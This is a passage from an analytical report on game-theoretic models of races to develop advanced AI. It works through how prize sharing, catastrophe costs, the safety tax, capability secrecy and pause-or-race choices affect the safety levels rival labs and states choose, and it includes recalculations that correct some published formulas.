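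One way to lower W is to share the prize. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, studied a proposal for AI firms to promise a large part of any extremely large profits to good causes. Suppose that the winner gives away a share τ, and let w measure how bad it is for a firm that the money goes to those causes, on a scale where 0 is as good as winning it and 1 is as bad as a catastrophe. The pledge then has the same effect on safety as changing W to

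W·(1 − τ)/(1 − τ·w)

Bova and colleagues assumed that the better performer always wins, but the expression also holds for the logistic when C = 0, because the pledge changes only the payoffs. If firms pledge half the prize and w is 0.2, W falls from 1 to 0.56. With m = 4, safety at parity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.585 even though the winner gives half the prize away. The pledge is difficult to enforce because, as Bova and colleagues acknowledge, a firm with that much profit might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings meant to hold it to its promise.

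#### The cost of catastrophe

Raising C from 0 to 1 in the first case of the table moves both sides from half safety to full safety. Each side's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.5, because the worse catastrophe deters both from cutting safety. A smaller increase can leave them worse off. At C = 0.25, the risk of catastrophe is still 37.5 percent, and each side's expected payoff is 0.22.

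Full safety at parity requires C to be at least a·m·W/2 − 1. For m = 10 and W = 1, that is 4, so a catastrophe must be at least four times as bad as a safe win is good. AI developers may not see the stakes that way, and the sides may disagree. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that autocracies may care less about a disaster than democracies do. In their model, a democracy also takes less care against an autocratic rival than against another democracy, because it has to keep up.

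#### The safety tax

In the formula, halving a, the cost of one more unit of safety, doubles s*. This doesn't show that lowering the cost of safety is always good, because a safety breakthrough can lower the total cost without lowering a. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, trace the term "safety tax" to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, and note that reducing the tax is an active area of research.

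Suppose a breakthrough lets each side reach a safety level of 0.3 without losing performance, while each further unit of safety reduces performance as much as before. At m = 4, W = 1 and C = 0, both sides were already at 0.5. Their performance now improves by the same amount, so neither gains on the other and their incentive to cut safety at 0.5 is unchanged. They stay at 0.5, and the breakthrough has no effect on risk. If the breakthrough instead lets them reach 0.6 without losing performance, both move to 0.6, because going lower would no longer improve performance.

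Modeling Cooperation, a research group that models AI competition, describes the same pattern in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, using a more general model of the trade-off. Competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety advance, an effect known as risk compensation, until the advance is large enough that taking more risk no longer improves performance. The group adds that in rare cases total risk can even rise.

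The straight-line tax is a simplification, because the last precautions probably reduce performance more than the first. If performance is instead capability − s², full safety reduces performance by the same total, but more of the reduction comes from the last units of safety. The equilibrium safety level at parity becomes √((1 + C)/(m·W)). With W = 1 and C = 0, this gives 0.71 at m = 2, 0.5 at m = 4, and 0.32 at m = 10, compared with full safety, 0.5, and 0.2 under the straight-line tax. A rising tax therefore makes full safety harder to reach but leaves more safety in steep races.

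### When one side is ahead

Away from parity, the two sides' conditions have to hold together. With a = 1, W = 1 and C = 0, they become

s₁ = 1/(m·(1 − p)) and s₂ = 1/(m·p)

as long as neither exceeds 1. These give each side's safety once p is known, but p itself depends on both safety levels. The easiest way through is to work backward, by choosing p and finding the lead that produces it. The logistic rule turns p into a performance gap of ln(p/(1 − p))/m, and the lead is that gap plus the extra safety the leader takes on:

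Δ = ln(p/(1 − p))/m + s₁ − s₂

Let m be 4 and suppose that the leader wins 60 percent of the time. Its safety is 1/(4 × 0.4) = 0.625, and the laggard's is 1/(4 × 0.6) = 0.417. The performance gap is ln(1.5)/4 = 0.101, so the lead is 0.101 + 0.208, or about 0.31. The risk of catastrophe is

1 − (0.6 × 0.625 + 0.4 × 0.417) = 0.46

compared with 0.50 at parity. The same calculation for other values of p gives:

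| Lead, Δ | Leader wins | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.31 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.42 | 46% |
| 0.69 | 70% | 0.83 | 0.36 | 31% |
| 0.94 | 75% | 1.00 | 0.33 | 17% |
| 1.27 | 90% | 1.00 | 0.28 | 7% |

In this example, a side with a lead of 0.31 would win 78 percent of the time if both sides took equal care. The leader wins only 60 percent of the time because it uses about two-thirds of its lead to be safer. The laggard takes less care because it is less likely to end up running its own system. It wins only 40 percent of the time, but its wins account for slightly more than half of the total risk.

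The risk falls slowly at first because the leader's extra care and the laggard's recklessness nearly cancel out. Once the leader reaches full safety, it puts any further lead into performance, and all remaining risk comes from cases where the laggard wins.

With a smaller winner's advantage, a laggard in a steep race can become more careful as it falls further behind. At m = 10, W = 0.5 and C = 0, its safety first falls from 0.40 to 0.39, when the leader's chance of winning is about 59 percent, then rises to 0.62 by the time the leader is fully careful. Losing to such a careful leader is less bad, so the laggard has less reason to take risks.

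A race can also be more dangerous when one side leads than when the sides are equal. At m = 2, W = 1 and C = 0, equal sides are both fully careful. If one has a lead of 0.5, it remains fully careful, but the other lowers its safety to 0.78, and the risk rises from zero to about 8 percent. Whether it is better for rivals to be close or far apart therefore depends on how steep the race is and whether equal sides would have been careful.

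Closing the gap between developers can also be dangerous in models that don't use the logistic curve, which matters to governments deciding whom to subsidize. Jensen and colleagues studied subsidies in a model with a ratio rule, where each side buys computing power and divides it between safety and performance. When safety and performance conflict strongly, subsidies that bring the sides closer together lead both to cut corners. Subsidizing the more productive side is usually safer, and a large enough subsidy to one side can make the risk as low as desired. Subsidizing a side that is only somewhat more concerned about safety often raises the risk, but subsidizing one that is much more concerned typically lowers it.

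Emery-Xu and colleagues offer two historical cases in which rivals knew how far apart they were. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States knew it was a close second, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a satellite project he had let slip. A US test failed that December before the first success in January. By contrast, most states without nuclear weapons know they are far behind and have accepted a treaty against building them. The cases fit the model's prediction that close rivals race harder, but neither shows how much safety anyone gave up. States also had other reasons to sign the treaty, such as access to civilian nuclear technology.

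### Back to a certain win

As m grows, the logistic race should approach the one that Armstrong and colleagues solved. Emery-Xu and colleagues proved that it does, and the conditions for equilibrium show how. Keep a = 1 and C = 0, and let the lead be above zero but less than W. The laggard's condition is

s₂ − s₁·(1 − W) = 1/(m·p)

Since the leader wins at least half the time, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as m grows, so s₂ approaches (1 − W)·s₁. The leader's condition makes its odds of winning grow roughly in proportion to m. The performance gap is the logarithm of those odds divided by m, and because a logarithm grows much more slowly than m, the gap also shrinks to zero. In the limit, the leader uses its whole lead for extra safety:

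Δ = s₁ − s₂ = s₁ − (1 − W)·s₁ = W·s₁

So s₁ = Δ/W, as in the original model, and s₂ = (1 − W)·Δ/W. At parity, s* = 2/(m·W) also goes to zero, which is the collapse described at the start.

For a lead of 0.31 with W = 1, the approach to the limit looks like this:

| Steepness, m | Leader wins | Leader's safety | Laggard's safety | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60% | 0.63 | 0.42 | 46% |
| 10 | 72% | 0.36 | 0.14 | 71% |
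| 20 | 83% | 0.29 | 0.06 | 75% |
| 100 | 97% | 0.29 | 0.01 | 72% |
| No limit | 100% | 0.31 | 0 | 69% |

The risk peaks at a steepness of roughly 20 to 30 and is lower in steeper races. At m = 20, the laggard has given up nearly all its safety but still wins about one race in six. In a steeper race, it is just as reckless but hardly ever wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations averaged over many possible leads. Risk rose sharply with steepness, then declined slightly above about m = 20. A little luck in a steep race can therefore create more risk than no luck, because the less careful side sometimes wins.

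## What changes when capabilities are hidden

The results so far assume that each side knows its own capability and its rival's. Labs and states usually keep at least part of their capabilities secret. Armstrong and colleagues compared races with different amounts of knowledge about capabilities and concluded that more knowledge generally makes a race more dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with a logistic win probability. They found that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in steep races, but this finding depends on a formula that fails a simple check.

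### Three states of knowledge

In both models, each side's capability is an independent random draw from 0 to μ, with every value equally likely. Both sides know this range. Emery-Xu and colleagues otherwise keep the earlier set-up, with a = 1 and C = 0.

The three cases differ in what the sides know when they choose:

- With no information, neither side knows any capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI was close to this case, because organizations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build.
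- With private information, each side knows only its own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the example of the Soviet biological weapons program, which worked in closed cities that most maps left out.
- With public information, both sides know both capabilities, through spying or open demonstrations such as the American and Soviet hydrogen bomb tests of 1952 and 1953.

Uncertainty about capabilities is different from the luck that m describes. Capabilities are fixed before the sides choose their safety levels, so a side could in principle find them out, whereas luck comes afterward and neither side can know it in advance.

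### Finding an equilibrium under uncertainty

When a side doesn't know its rival's capability, it must choose the safety level that is best on average over the rivals it might face. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a pair of plans, one for each side, that are best replies to each other in this average sense.

The case with no information is the simplest, because a side that knows nothing can only pick a single number. In equilibrium, both pick the same s and each wins half the time. One more unit of safety is then worth 1/2, since a side benefits from its own care only when it wins. The same unit lowers its chance of winning by r, the average of m·p·(1 − p) over all possible gaps in capability, and each unit of that chance is worth s·W. Setting 1/2 equal to r·s·W gives

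s = 1/(2·r·W)

or full safety if this is more than 1. If both capabilities were certain to be equal, r would be m/4 and the formula would give 2/(m·W), the result for known parity.

Emery-Xu and colleagues use μ = 1.44 and W = 0.9 in their main chart. At m = 10, r is 0.628, compared with 2.5 at parity, because most pairs of capabilities are too far apart for a little extra performance to matter. Each side chooses a safety level of about 0.885, and the risk of catastrophe is 11 percent. If the two sides knew they were equal, each would choose 0.22, and the risk would be 78 percent.

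With private information, a plan is a rule, s(x), that gives a safety level for every capability x a side might have. For each x below full safety, the rule has to satisfy

average of p = average of m·p·(1 − p)·[s(x) − (1 − W)·s(y)]

where both averages are over the rival's possible capabilities, y. The left side is the value of a little more safety, and the right side is what the side loses by being less likely to win. In the limit of infinite steepness, the solution is s(x) = x/(1 + W), up to a maximum of 1. More capable sides take more care, as in the race with known capabilities, and the least capable take almost none.

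With public information, both sides know the size of the lead and play the race from the previous section accordingly. The overall risk is the risk in that race, averaged over all possible leads.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give proofs that each case has exactly one equilibrium of the kind they study, that risk rises with m in the first two cases unless the risk is zero, and that no information is always at least as safe as private information. They computed the risk in the public case numerically. They also computed the steepness at which public information becomes the more dangerous case, for one choice of μ and W.

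### The claim that information is dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues called their result an information hazard, meaning a harm that comes from spreading true information. With μ = 2 and W = 1, their formulas give a risk of zero with no information, 33 percent with private information and 42 percent with public information.

When capabilities vary widely, public information is more dangerous than private information. With private information, only a weak side takes large risks, and in a race without luck it wins only if its rival is even weaker. The chance that both sides are this weak falls as 1/μ². With public information, the winner takes large risks whenever its rival is close behind, even if both are very capable, and the chance of such a close race falls only as 1/μ.

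Armstrong and colleagues themselves noted that public information can be safer than private information when W and μ are both low. With both at 0.5, for example, the risk is 50 percent with no information, 78 percent with private information and 67 percent with public information. Their formulas imply that public information is more dangerous than private only if μ is above 1.44 when W = 0.9, or above 1.67 when W = 0.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a different inequality for this threshold, which does not follow from the 2013 formulas and would put the threshold at 2.84 for W = 0.9. Their chart nevertheless uses μ = 1.44, where public and private information are equally dangerous in the infinitely steep race.

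### Far apart or close together

Publishing capabilities lets rivals see how far apart they are. They have less reason to compete if the gap is large, but they cut safety to get ahead if it is small.

When m = 10, W = 0.9 and capabilities range from 0 to 1.44, a side that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of about 0.80 if that capability is 1.32 and about 0.19 if it is 0.12. (These two levels are original calculations from the condition above.) If two sides at 1.32 learn that they are equal, both drop from 0.80 to 0.22. If a side at 1.32 instead learns that its rival is at 0.12, it rises to full safety and the rival's level hardly changes. Two sides at 0.12 that learn they are equal become slightly safer, rising from 0.19 to 0.22, because neither has to fear a much stronger opponent.

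Which effect is larger depends on m. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the second is larger when m is above about 6, so public information is more dangerous than private, as Armstrong and colleagues had said. Below that, the reverse is true. They explain that as m falls, luck matters more, and small cuts in safety no longer decide a race between close rivals. Rivals who know they are close therefore cut safety much less. Sides that don't know where they stand adjust more slowly, and a reckless laggard becomes more likely to win.

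#### A check on the switch at m = 6

The published rule for private information is

s(x) = ∫₋∞ˣ F(c)^W dc / F(x)^W

where F is the distribution of a side's capability plus the difference between the two sides' luck. One way to test it is to let μ shrink to zero. Both capabilities are then the same and both sides know it, so there is nothing left to hide and all three cases should give the same answer. At W = 1, that answer is 2/m. The published rule for no information gives 2/m, but the one for private information gives about 1.39/m. At m = 10, it puts safety at 0.14 instead of 0.20.

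The rule adds luck to the rival's capability and then mistakenly lets the rival's safety depend on the total, as if the rival knew its luck when it chose. In the race Emery-Xu and colleagues define, luck comes after both sides have chosen. The difference is large in races of moderate steepness but disappears as m goes to infinity, because no luck is left.

The table compares the risk of catastrophe in each case for μ = 1.44 and W = 0.9. The recalculated column comes from solving the condition for private information directly, for six evenly spaced capabilities. These figures are original calculations and could be off by about a percentage point.

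| Steepness, m | No information | Private, published rule | Private, recalculated | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 28% | 13% | 18% |
| 5 | 1% | 41% | 30% | 39% |
| 10 | 11% | 47% | 44% | 52% |
| No limit | 20% | 49% | 49% | 49% |

With the published rule, private information is more dangerous than public information at m = 3 and m = 5 but safer at m = 10, consistent with the reported switch at 6. In the recalculated column, private information is safer at all three finite values. Low steepness still makes every version of the race safer, but for these values it is not a reason to publish capabilities.

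This doesn't show that secrecy is always better. The exception Armstrong and colleagues found comes from the infinitely steep race, so it doesn't depend on the faulty rule. It applies to rivals who would not much mind losing and whose capabilities are likely to be similar. That is nearly the opposite of the published advice that openness helps most when the race is not steep.

### When the loser's safety also counts

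So far, only the winner can cause a catastrophe. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax this because real races involve a series of tests, and each side's tests carry some risk whoever finishes first. They give the winner's safety a weight of γ (gamma) and the loser's a weight of 1 − γ:

overall safety = γ·(winner's safety) + (1 − γ)·(loser's safety)

Setting γ = 1 gives the original model, and at γ = 0.5 the two sides matter equally. Lowering γ increases the risk for two reasons.

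One effect is selection. The loser is usually the less capable side, which tends to take less care, so giving the loser more weight lowers overall safety even if neither side changes its behavior. The other effect is free riding, where each side takes less care because it keeps less of the benefit of its own caution.

A race with known capabilities shows how much selection and free riding each add to the risk. In the example from the previous section, with m = 4, W = 1 and a lead of 0.31, the leader chose a safety level of 0.625 and the laggard 0.417, and the risk was 46 percent. If γ falls to 0.5 and both keep those levels, overall safety is the average of the two and the risk rises to 48 percent. Selection accounts for this increase of two percentage points. But both sides now want to take less care. In the new equilibrium, the leader chooses about 0.40 and the laggard about 0.10, and each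 wins half the time. The risk is then 75 percent, with the further 27 points due to free riding.

With no information, selection plays no part, because both sides choose the same safety level. The effect of γ is then to multiply that level, before any cap at 1, by

γ + (1 − γ)·(1 − W)

At W = 0.9 and γ = 0.5, the multiplier is 0.55. For the values in the chart, the risk rises from 11 to 51 percent at m = 10, and from 1 to 46 percent at m = 5. Ignorance gives much less protection when a losing project can also cause a catastrophe. Free riding is worse between bitter rivals. At γ = 0.5, the multiplier halves safety when W is 1 but reduces it by only a quarter when W is 0.5, because a side that minds losing less also cares more about whether its rival's win is safe.

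Emery-Xu and colleagues charted the risk at m = 5 and m = 10 for both private and public information, and found that it rises steadily as γ falls from 1 to 0.5. They add that under private information, if W is below 1, low-capability sides take more care because their safety matters to them even when they lose. The most reckless sides are then those of moderately high capability, which win more often.

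Emery-Xu and colleagues compare free riding with air pollution. They note that states have cut sulfur emissions far more than nitrogen oxides since 1985, and attribute this to each state keeping more of the benefit of its own sulfur cuts. For AI, γ depends on what happens to the project that comes second. It is close to 1 if that project stops or copies the winner's safety methods, and lower if the second project's unfinished system is already powerful enough to do damage.

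### What history can say

Emery-Xu and colleagues use two cases of secrecy to illustrate the model. In one, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted in October 1957 that factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The United States quickly built up its own force, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had only 4 such missiles to its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that credible disclosure might have prevented a dangerous race.

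The dates only partly fit that explanation. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000 missiles, so most of the build-up came after it knew it was ahead. The model is also about how much care goes into development, while this case is about the number of weapons.

The other case is South Africa, which worked on nuclear weapons in secret from 1971, completed its first in 1979 and had built five more by 1990. Its rivals did not know how far behind they were, and no race followed. This fits the prediction that secrecy protects against a close race, but South Africa was also hiding its program from the United States and the Soviet Union, neither of which wanted it to have the bomb. One case is not enough to separate the effect of secrecy from whatever else kept its neighbors from building weapons.

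### When disclosure would lower the risk

Emery-Xu and colleagues advise openness early in a technology's development, when steepness is low, and secrecy near the end, when it is high. After the correction, low steepness alone doesn't support openness. A government would also need to know how widely capabilities are likely to vary, how much each side minds losing, and whether a losing project could cause a catastrophe.

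Steepness is easier to judge by the chances of winning it implies. Suppose two labs are equally capable, but one does no safety work while the other is fully careful. With a = 1, the careless lab would win 95 percent of the time at m = 3 and 99.8 percent at m = 6, so even m = 3 describes a race in which cutting corners gives a lab a large advantage. If the careless lab would win only 70 or 80 percent of the time, the steepness is about 1, and both labs would be fully careful for the values in the table, whatever they knew.

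The comparison also covers only fixed policies, chosen before anyone knows how large the lead is. A government that already knows the lead faces a different choice, because revealing a very large lead can persuade both sides to relax, while revealing a very small one sets off the cuts in safety described above. But if it published only large leads, rivals would learn to treat silence as a sign that the race is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave voluntary disclosure and spying to later work.

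Seeing a rival's actions is also different from knowing its capabilities. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms decide when to stop advancing a dangerous technology, and each sees immediately when the other stops. Even so, the technology reaches at least a minimum level in every equilibrium, because the last firm still working has at least as strong a reason to continue as a monopolist would.

A lab may also reveal its capability by accident when it tries to warn people. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that finds verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability and can publish it. Defenders use the warning to protect themselves, for example by fixing vulnerable software, but a rival may infer from it that the lab is ahead, and speed up. Labs with an advanced project lose more when that happens, so they stay silent more often.

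In Ding's numerical example, 18 percent of advanced labs with evidence of danger publish it, compared with 28 percent of other labs with such evidence, and the rival speeds up after 61 percent of warnings. A larger reward for publishing brings out more warnings but also makes the rival more likely to respond to each one, so a large enough reward raises the risk of an accident. Adding a confidential channel to defenders works better. When labs can use both this channel and public warnings, the rival speeds up after only 8 percent of public warnings, and reporting lowers the probability of an accident more than six times as much as with public warnings alone. The numbers are illustrative, and the result requires that the rival cannot see confidential reports, so that defenders can learn about a danger without the rival learning how close the race is.

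## When each side can only pause or race

In the races solved so far, a side can choose any safety level between 0 and 1. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments decide in coarser steps, so they give each of their two superpowers only two options. A state can pause (s = 1, with no risk of catastrophe) or race (s = 0.85, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins). They ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be for a purely self-interested state to pause. They find that racing is not always the better choice for such a state, contrary to what critics of a moratorium on superintelligence say. This result depends on a kind of pause in which somebody still wins the race.

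### How racing shifts the curve

With 1/σ as the steepness, the leader's chance of winning when both sides make the same choice is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A side that races alone gains 1 − s = 0.15 of performance, because the safety tax is 1. This shifts the curve by

B = (1 − s)/σ

and multiplies that side's odds of winning by e^B. At σ = 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds rise by a factor of 4.5, which is why a state that races alone at parity wins 82 percent of the time. If both race, the two shifts cancel, but the winner now has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

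### Two thresholds for each side

The leader's best choice depends on what the laggard does. Suppose first that the laggard pauses, and write p⁺ for the leader's chance of winning if it races alone. Pausing pays the leader p + (1 − p)(1 − W), and racing pays p⁺·[s − (1 − s)·C] + (1 − p⁺)(1 − W). Subtracting 1 − W from both leaves the condition for pausing:

p·W ≥ p⁺·[W − (1 − s)(1 + C)]

Dividing by p⁺ and rearranging gives

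(1 − s)(1 + C) ≥ W·(1 − p/p⁺)

Since racing multiplies the odds by e^B, p/p⁺ equals p + (1 − p)·e^(−B). The leader therefore pauses alongside a pausing laggard if

C ≥ W·(1 − e^(−B))·(1 − p)/(1 − s) − 1

Now suppose that the laggard races, and write p⁻ for the leader's chance of winning if it pauses anyway. If the leader races too, a win and a loss carry the same risk of catastrophe, so winning is worth s·W more than losing. If it pauses, its own win is perfectly safe, and winning is worth (1 − s)(1 + C) + s·W more than losing. Pausing is better if

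p⁻·[(1 − s)(1 + C) + s·W] ≥ p·s·W

Here p/p⁻ equals p + (1 − p)·e^B, which gives the second threshold:

C ≥ s·W·(e^B − 1)·(1 − p)/(1 − s) − 1

Both formulas contain 1 − p, the leader's chance of losing when the sides make the same choice. The laggard's chance is p, so replacing 1 − p with p gives its thresholds. A catastrophe must be worse to deter the laggard than to deter the leader, because the laggard has more to gain from extra speed.

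Roussel and colleagues plot these thresholds on charts. Unless a source is named, the numbers in the rest of this section are this report's own calculations from their formulas.

At parity, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, the first threshold is C = 1.59 and the second is 8.86. They differ mainly because racing adds much more risk against a pausing rival than against a racing one. Against a pausing rival, racing raises a side's chance of a safe win by 19.5 points, from 50 to 69.5 percent, and the risk of catastrophe from zero to 12.3 percent. A side therefore does better to pause once a catastrophe is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Against a racing rival, the risk is already 12.3 percent if the side pauses. Racing raises it by only 2.7 points, to 15 percent, and raises the chance of a safe win by 24.3 points, so C has to be almost 9 before a side would rather pause.

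With σ = 0.2, speed has less effect on who wins, and the thresholds fall to 0.76 and 2.16. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 while keeping σ at 0.1 reduces them to 0.81 and 5.91.

### Four possible outcomes

Comparing C with the four thresholds gives four situations, which Roussel and colleagues call worlds:

- In "Safe Harmony", the only equilibrium is for both sides to pause.
- In "Preemption", the only equilibrium is for both to race.
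- In "Trust", both pausing and both racing are equilibria, and each side prefers the first but will race if it expects its rival to.
- In "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races.

The table gives the values of C that produce each one when W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

| Lead, Δ | Both race | Either is stable | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | below 1.59 | 1.59 to 8.86 | – | above 8.86 |
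| 0.1 | below 2.79 | 2.79 to 4.31 | – | above 4.31 |
| 0.2 | below 1.35 | – | 1.35 to 3.56 | above 3.56 |
| 0.4 | – | – | below 4.09 | above 4.09 |

With a lead of 0.2 and C = 2, a leader that pauses while the laggard races still wins 62 percent of the time and gets a payoff of 0.51, compared with 0.45 if it races too. Against a paused leader, the laggard gets 0.21 by racing and 0.12 by pausing. The leader therefore pauses, the laggard races, and the risk of catastrophe is 5.7 percent.

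The third situation becomes the fourth when the lead reaches (1 − s) + σ·ln s, which is 0.13 here. That is slightly less than the 0.15 of performance a side gains by racing. Below this lead, a leader that pauses alone is likely to lose, so it will pause only if it trusts the laggard to do the same. Above it, the leader is willing to pause alone.

Roussel and colleagues say that the temptation to cut corners peaks when the states are evenly matched. Mutual racing does remain an equilibrium at higher costs of catastrophe at exact parity than at any other lead, but at those costs it is one of two equilibria. The range in which racing is the only equilibrium is widest at a lead of 0.13, where it extends to C = 3.1. A state that is slightly behind is harder to deter from racing than one that is level, and the leader's advantage is still too small for it to ignore its rival.

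When either outcome is stable, the payoffs at parity and C = 2 are:

| | Side 2 pauses | Side 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | −0.06, 0.45 |
| Side 1 races | 0.45, −0.06 | 0.13, 0.13 |

If both sides pause, neither gains by racing instead, but pausing alone is the worst result. A side should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will too. At C = 5, the required confidence falls to 20 percent.

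### Doubt about who wins and doubt about whether anyone can

σ cannot represent doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, because somebody always wins in the model. Yet Roussel and colleagues interpret it that way when they explain why a higher σ makes pausing more attractive.

The model can easily include doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. Let h be the probability that it is, and suppose that if it isn't, each state gets the same payoff v whether it paused or raced. Its expected payoff is then h times the payoff in the model, plus (1 − h)·v. The second term is the same for both choices, and multiplying by h shrinks the difference between them without changing its sign, so every threshold stays the same. A state that thinks superintelligence is probably impossible therefore makes the same choice as one that is certain it is coming. Doubt would matter only if racing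 and pausing had different results in a world without superintelligence, for instance because racing wasted money or pausing gave up useful ordinary AI.

What the model does support is narrower: states are more willing to pause when extra speed makes less difference to who wins.

### One number for both speed and risk

The value s = 0.85 sets both the risk a racing side takes and, through B, how much speed that side gains. Roussel and colleagues base the value on surveys about risk. In one survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers, they report, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes such as permanent loss of human control, and respondents to an earlier survey put the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome at 31 percent. These answers don't measure how much faster a racing state would be.

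Letting the safety tax, a, differ from 1 separates the performance gain from the risk, because racing then gains a·(1 − s) of performance. The next table compares the published assumption with one that holds the gain at 0.15 while the risk varies. Each cell gives the two thresholds at parity, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. A mutual pause is stable above the first threshold and is the only equilibrium above the second.

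| Risk taken by racing | Speed gained equals risk | Speed gained stays at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.93 and 5.16 | 6.77 and 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.59 and 8.86 | 1.59 and 8.86 |
| 30% | 0.58 and 21.3 | 0.29 and 3.06 |

If new evidence doubled the estimated risk of racing from 15 to 30 percent, pausing should become easier for a state to justify. The right-hand column shows this, with the second threshold falling from 8.86 to 3.06. Under the published assumption, the threshold instead rises to 21.3, because that assumption also makes racing twice as effective. A reader who wants to use a different risk estimate in the model therefore needs a separate estimate of what racing gains.

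### Smaller cuts in safety

Restricting each side to two options also rules out a modest violation. Suppose that both sides are equal and have agreed to pause, with C = 2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1. The agreement looks stable, since C is above 1.59. But one side might cut its safety by less than 15 points:

| Cut in safety | Chance of winning | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.50 |
| 5 points | 62% | 0.53 |
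| 10 points | 73% | 0.51 |
| 15 points | 82% | 0.45 |

Cheating is worthwhile if the cut is smaller than about 11 points, but a full-scale race goes beyond that. The first few points increase the chance of winning the most, because the curve is steepest at parity, while each point adds to the risk that a win ends in catastrophe.

If the rival makes the same 5-point cut, each side gets 0.375, which is worse than the 0.50 from an honest pause. But a side that stays honest against a cheating rival gets only 0.32. So at the same value of C, the same two states are in a trust game if the only alternative to pausing is a 15-point cut, and in a prisoner's dilemma if it is a 5-point cut.

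They would also cut safety by more than 5 points. If they can choose any level, the formula for continuous safety puts both at 0.6, with a 40 percent risk of catastrophe and an expected payoff of −0.5 each. The two-option model therefore misses two dangers, because it leaves out the small cuts that undermine a pause and doesn't let racing states go below 0.85.

By the same formula, full safety is stable against every possible cut in this example only if C is at least 4. As the permitted cut shrinks toward zero, both published thresholds approach this value, so the range in which both outcomes are stable disappears. This agrees with the earlier result that equal sides with a free choice of safety have only one equilibrium. Trust is a problem in this one-shot race only because the sides must choose between options that are far apart. Roussel and colleagues attribute the "Trust" and "Subversion"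 worlds partly to using two discrete policies and letting a catastrophe be worse than a defeat.

They also suggest adding a third option, in which a state emphasizes safety more but keeps developing. They expect a "Goldilocks-zone" where this is rational under very specific circumstances, but a simple version suggests that the zone could be fairly wide. If equal sides can choose 1, 0.95 or 0.85, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, both choosing 0.95 is an equilibrium whenever C is between about 2.0 and 5.2. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium throughout that range, and a mutual pause now requires C to be at least 2.93.

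The best defense of the two-option model is that a treaty could make the choice closer to binary. For example, a ban on training runs above a certain size sets a limit that inspectors can check more easily than a general level of care. At C = 2, inspectors would most need to catch small violations, because a state would not want to race openly against a rival that complied with the treaty.

### If a pause means stopping

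In the model, two states that both pause still develop superintelligence, slowly and with no risk, and one of them wins. This describes careful development well, but not a moratorium, because nobody gets the technology while a moratorium holds.

Suppose instead that pausing means stopping, and that each state values a world without superintelligence at Q. A state that races alone now wins for certain and gets 0.85 − 0.15·C, so a mutual stop is stable if

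C ≥ (0.85 − Q)/0.15

If Q is 0.5, halfway between a safe win and a safe loss at W = 1, this requires C to be at least 2.33, compared with 1.59 in the original model. If a state is less satisfied with the status quo and puts Q at 0.2, C must be at least 4.33. So the value a state places on the status quo, which the original model leaves out, matters as much as its fear of catastrophe.

The change is larger for a state whose rival is racing. In the published model, a state that pauses alone at parity still wins 18 percent of the time, and its win is safe. A state that has really stopped can't win, and stopping doesn't reduce the risk from its rival. At parity, the payoff from racing is then 0.425 higher than from pausing, however large the cost of catastrophe C is, and a leader gains even more by racing. Pausing is therefore never the only equilibrium, and a leader never pauses while the laggard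 races. A state has a self-interested reason to join a moratorium only if its rival stops too.

### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organization, built a simpler game. Two countries each choose between baseline and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can stand in for human thinking on most economically and militarily relevant tasks. Baseline development is slower and more careful, but it doesn't stop.

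The first country to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If only one accelerates, the baseline country comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both incur an expected loss c. A country that accelerates against a baseline rival raises its chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, so accelerating pays if

(0.5 − x)·(A − B) > c

In that case the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Otherwise, mutual restraint is also possible. If x is the 18 percent chance from the logistic model, restraint requires c to be more than 32 percent of the gap between coming first and second.

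Once the rival accelerates, c no longer affects a country's choice. Both countries bear it even if the careful one wins, so accelerating as well improves a country's chances without adding to c. The RAND model therefore has no case in which restraint is the only equilibrium. The logistic model has one because only the winner's care matters there, so a careful side lowers the risk if it has some chance of winning. Abraham and colleagues would like to relax the assumption that c is the same whether one or both countries accelerate, and they note that the game would change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

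In one version of their repeated game, both countries stay at baseline until either accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Let h be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. If ordinary AI earns the same in the meantime whatever the countries do, their condition for restraint simplifies to

c > h·(0.5 − x)·(A − B)

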